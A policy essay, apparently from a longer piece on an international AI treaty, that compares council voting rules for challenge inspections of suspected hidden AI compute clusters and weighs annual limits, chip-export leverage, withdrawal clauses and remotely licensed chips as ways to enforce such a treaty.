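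The council would still have to set the thresholds and revise them often, since AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do. It could use a procedure from MIRI's draft, which lets the head of the technical staff tighten certain limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the council had two members and decided by consensus, either power could make the change lapse by withholding approval. Still, governments would probably find it easier to agree on a threshold in advance than on an inspection of a named country, because they would not yet know whose sites would cross it.

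### One request under five rules

Imagine that one state asks a 51-seat council to inspect an undeclared building in another, and that neither has a seat. Twenty-three members want the inspection, ten oppose it and 18 abstain. The table applies five voting rules to these positions:

| Rule | Votes needed | Votes the motion gets | The inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, three quarters of all members | 39 to stop it | 10 | goes ahead |
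| Green light, majority of those present and voting | 17 of the 33 cast | 23 | goes ahead |
| Green light, majority of all members | 26 | 23 | fails by 3 |
| Green light, 30 votes | 30 | 23 | fails by 7 |
| Green light, two thirds of all members | 34 | 23 | fails by 11 |

The inspection request fails under three of the five rules, even though members who took a side favoured it by more than two to one. How the treaty counts abstentions matters more here than the size of the majority. The request would pass a rule requiring two thirds of the votes cast, which would be 22, but it falls short of a simple majority of all members.

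The rules also differ in how easily lobbying could change the result. Under the red light, the accused state would have only 28 of the 39 votes it needs even if it won over all 18 abstainers. Under the majority of votes cast, it would have to persuade 13 abstainers to vote against the inspection, producing a 23–23 tie. Under the thirty-vote rule, it needs no more votes, and the accuser must win seven more before the deadline.

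Suppose a weaker request has only five supporters, while 12 members oppose it and 34 abstain because they find the evidence poor but don't want to offend the accuser. The inspection still goes ahead under the red light, since 12 votes are far short of the 39 needed to block it. It fails under all three green-light rules that count every seat, as the stronger request did. Only under the majority of votes cast does the stronger request pass and the weaker one fail.

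That is a good reason to count only votes cast, as long as members judge the evidence at least partly on its merits. The treaty could combine this with a red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless more members vote to stop it than to allow it. The inspection would then go ahead after a tie or a missed meeting. Tibor Tóth proposed this rule in 2001 for investigating suspected biological attacks on another state's territory. The rule would also have stopped Russia's 2022 complaint about Ukrainian laboratories, even if neither Russia nor the United States had voted.

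But under this rule, a small group of allies could stop a sound request if most members abstain and nobody else defends it. Requiring at least a third of the council, 17 of 51, to vote for stopping an inspection would reduce this risk. It would also let more weak requests through, including the one that only 12 members opposed.

### The case for requiring approval

Espionage is probably the most serious objection to a red-light rule. A challenge inspection could take foreign experts into a building that holds military software or model weights worth billions of dollars. Governments already struggle to protect these from rival intelligence services, and they would not want to admit inspectors just because one rival had asked.

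A council vote is a poor way to protect secrets, because once the council approves an inspection, they are as exposed as they would have been under a red-light rule. Protection has to come from the rules on what inspectors may see and carry, which matter just as much after a unanimous vote. A green-light rule lowers the total risk by reducing the number of visits, but an annual limit does that more predictably.

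Supporters of a green light can also point to the risk of harassment. A rival could request inspections of a company's data centres whenever it was about to release a product, and the inspections could disrupt services that people depend on. An annual limit would limit the disruption. Twenty inspections a year, each lasting the 84 hours allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would add up to 70 days. A country with hundreds of large data centres could bear that, but it would be a heavy burden if it all fell on one company, so the treaty might also limit visits to any single site.

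The most practical argument for making inspections harder to approve is that China and the United States might not sign otherwise. China rejected a simple majority in the test-ban talks and secured the thirty-vote rule. US law reserves the power to refuse chemical weapons inspections. War on the Rocks quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government that believes this will want to control who enters its data centres. If either country stayed out, the treaty would restrict the other while its main competitor carried on.

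Both countries have, however, already accepted a red-light rule by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no request has ever tested their commitment and chemical weapons matter much less to their power than AI does. A weak inspection clause might still be worth accepting if it brought both into a treaty with good chip tracking and permanent monitoring of declared sites. It would be a bad deal if the rest of the treaty relied on challenge inspections to find hidden clusters.

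A council's approval can also give an inspection more authority. Refusing a demand backed by 30 governments looks worse than refusing one from a rival, and some hosts may care about that. North Korea, however, refused a demand that the IAEA's Board had made without a single vote against. A red light could provide some of the same authority, since a failed attempt to stop an inspection would also show that the host lacked support.

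### Which protections to combine

The two drafts protect the inspected state by requiring the council to approve each inspection, limiting the number of inspections per year and giving the state a say over the inspectors. Each protection addresses a reasonable fear, but together they leave the accusing state with little power. The annual limit and the vote largely duplicate each other, because a state that needs the council's approval each time can't easily use inspections to harass anyone.

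A treaty between the United States and China should limit the number of inspections instead of putting each one to a vote. Each side could have, say, ten challenge inspections a year by right. How much this would deter cheating depends on how good each side's intelligence is. If one lead in four pointed to a real hidden cluster, five inspections would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one. If the accuser were choosing at random among 100 buildings, one of which hid a cluster, ten inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it. Inspections by right therefore work best alongside satellites, chip records and protected whistleblowers.

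A larger treaty could use a red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it within about 12 hours. The council would count only the votes cast, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected could vote. Excluding these two states is fairer under this rule than under one that counts every seat, because a missing vote favours neither side. Their allies could still vote, and no treaty could easily define who counts as an ally. The treaty would also need an annual limit in case the council let too many weak requests through.

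Automatic triggers suit declared data centres, where meters and cameras can supply steady data that makes anomalies informative. There would be less data from undeclared sites, so it would be harder to avoid relying on human judgement about whether to inspect them. The book's proposal to let the agency's staff bring a case to the council would help there, and it would work better with a "red light" rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

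Penalties for abusive requests seem the least useful protection, because a divided council would seldom vote for them. Neither draft includes any in its articles on inspections and disputes. Penalising every inspection that finds nothing would be simpler, but it would deter honest accusers, who will often be wrong about a hidden site. An annual limit on requests already discourages abuse a little, since a state that wastes a request cannot use it again that year. As a reward, the treaty could return the request to any state whose inspection uncovers a violation.

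### Getting past a locked gate

No voting rule can force a government to admit inspectors to a building, so some proposals would penalise refusal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests allowing countries to import the best AI chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of AI. Few companies could supply a country that had been cut off. Belfield counts one to three firms at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use nuclear goods that suppliers control.

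This would put real pressure on most countries, but much less on the two that matter most, the United States and China. The United States controls many of the exports in question. China makes chips of its own, and Infostart reports that Trump gave this as his reason for selling it older American ones. Washington already refuses to sell China the newest chips, so it has less left to withhold.

Withdrawal is another way to keep inspectors out. North Korea needed to give only three months' notice to leave the NPT. Both AI drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. A state leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to ignore that duty, and the drafts would then expose it to sanctions or attack.

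The annotations to the book's treaty also mention ways to act without entering the building. Each of the two powers could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently shut the centres down. Or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, so that if a state refused an inspection, its licences would run out. A third idea is to put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Trump has since said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad.

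With licensed chips, delaying an inspection would work against the suspected state, because it would lose computing power. But a rival could also use the licences to threaten hospitals and banks that used the same machines, and engineers have yet to build locks that a determined state could not remove. A hidden cluster of older chips would have no locks, so finding it would still take a good lead and a government willing to admit inspectors.
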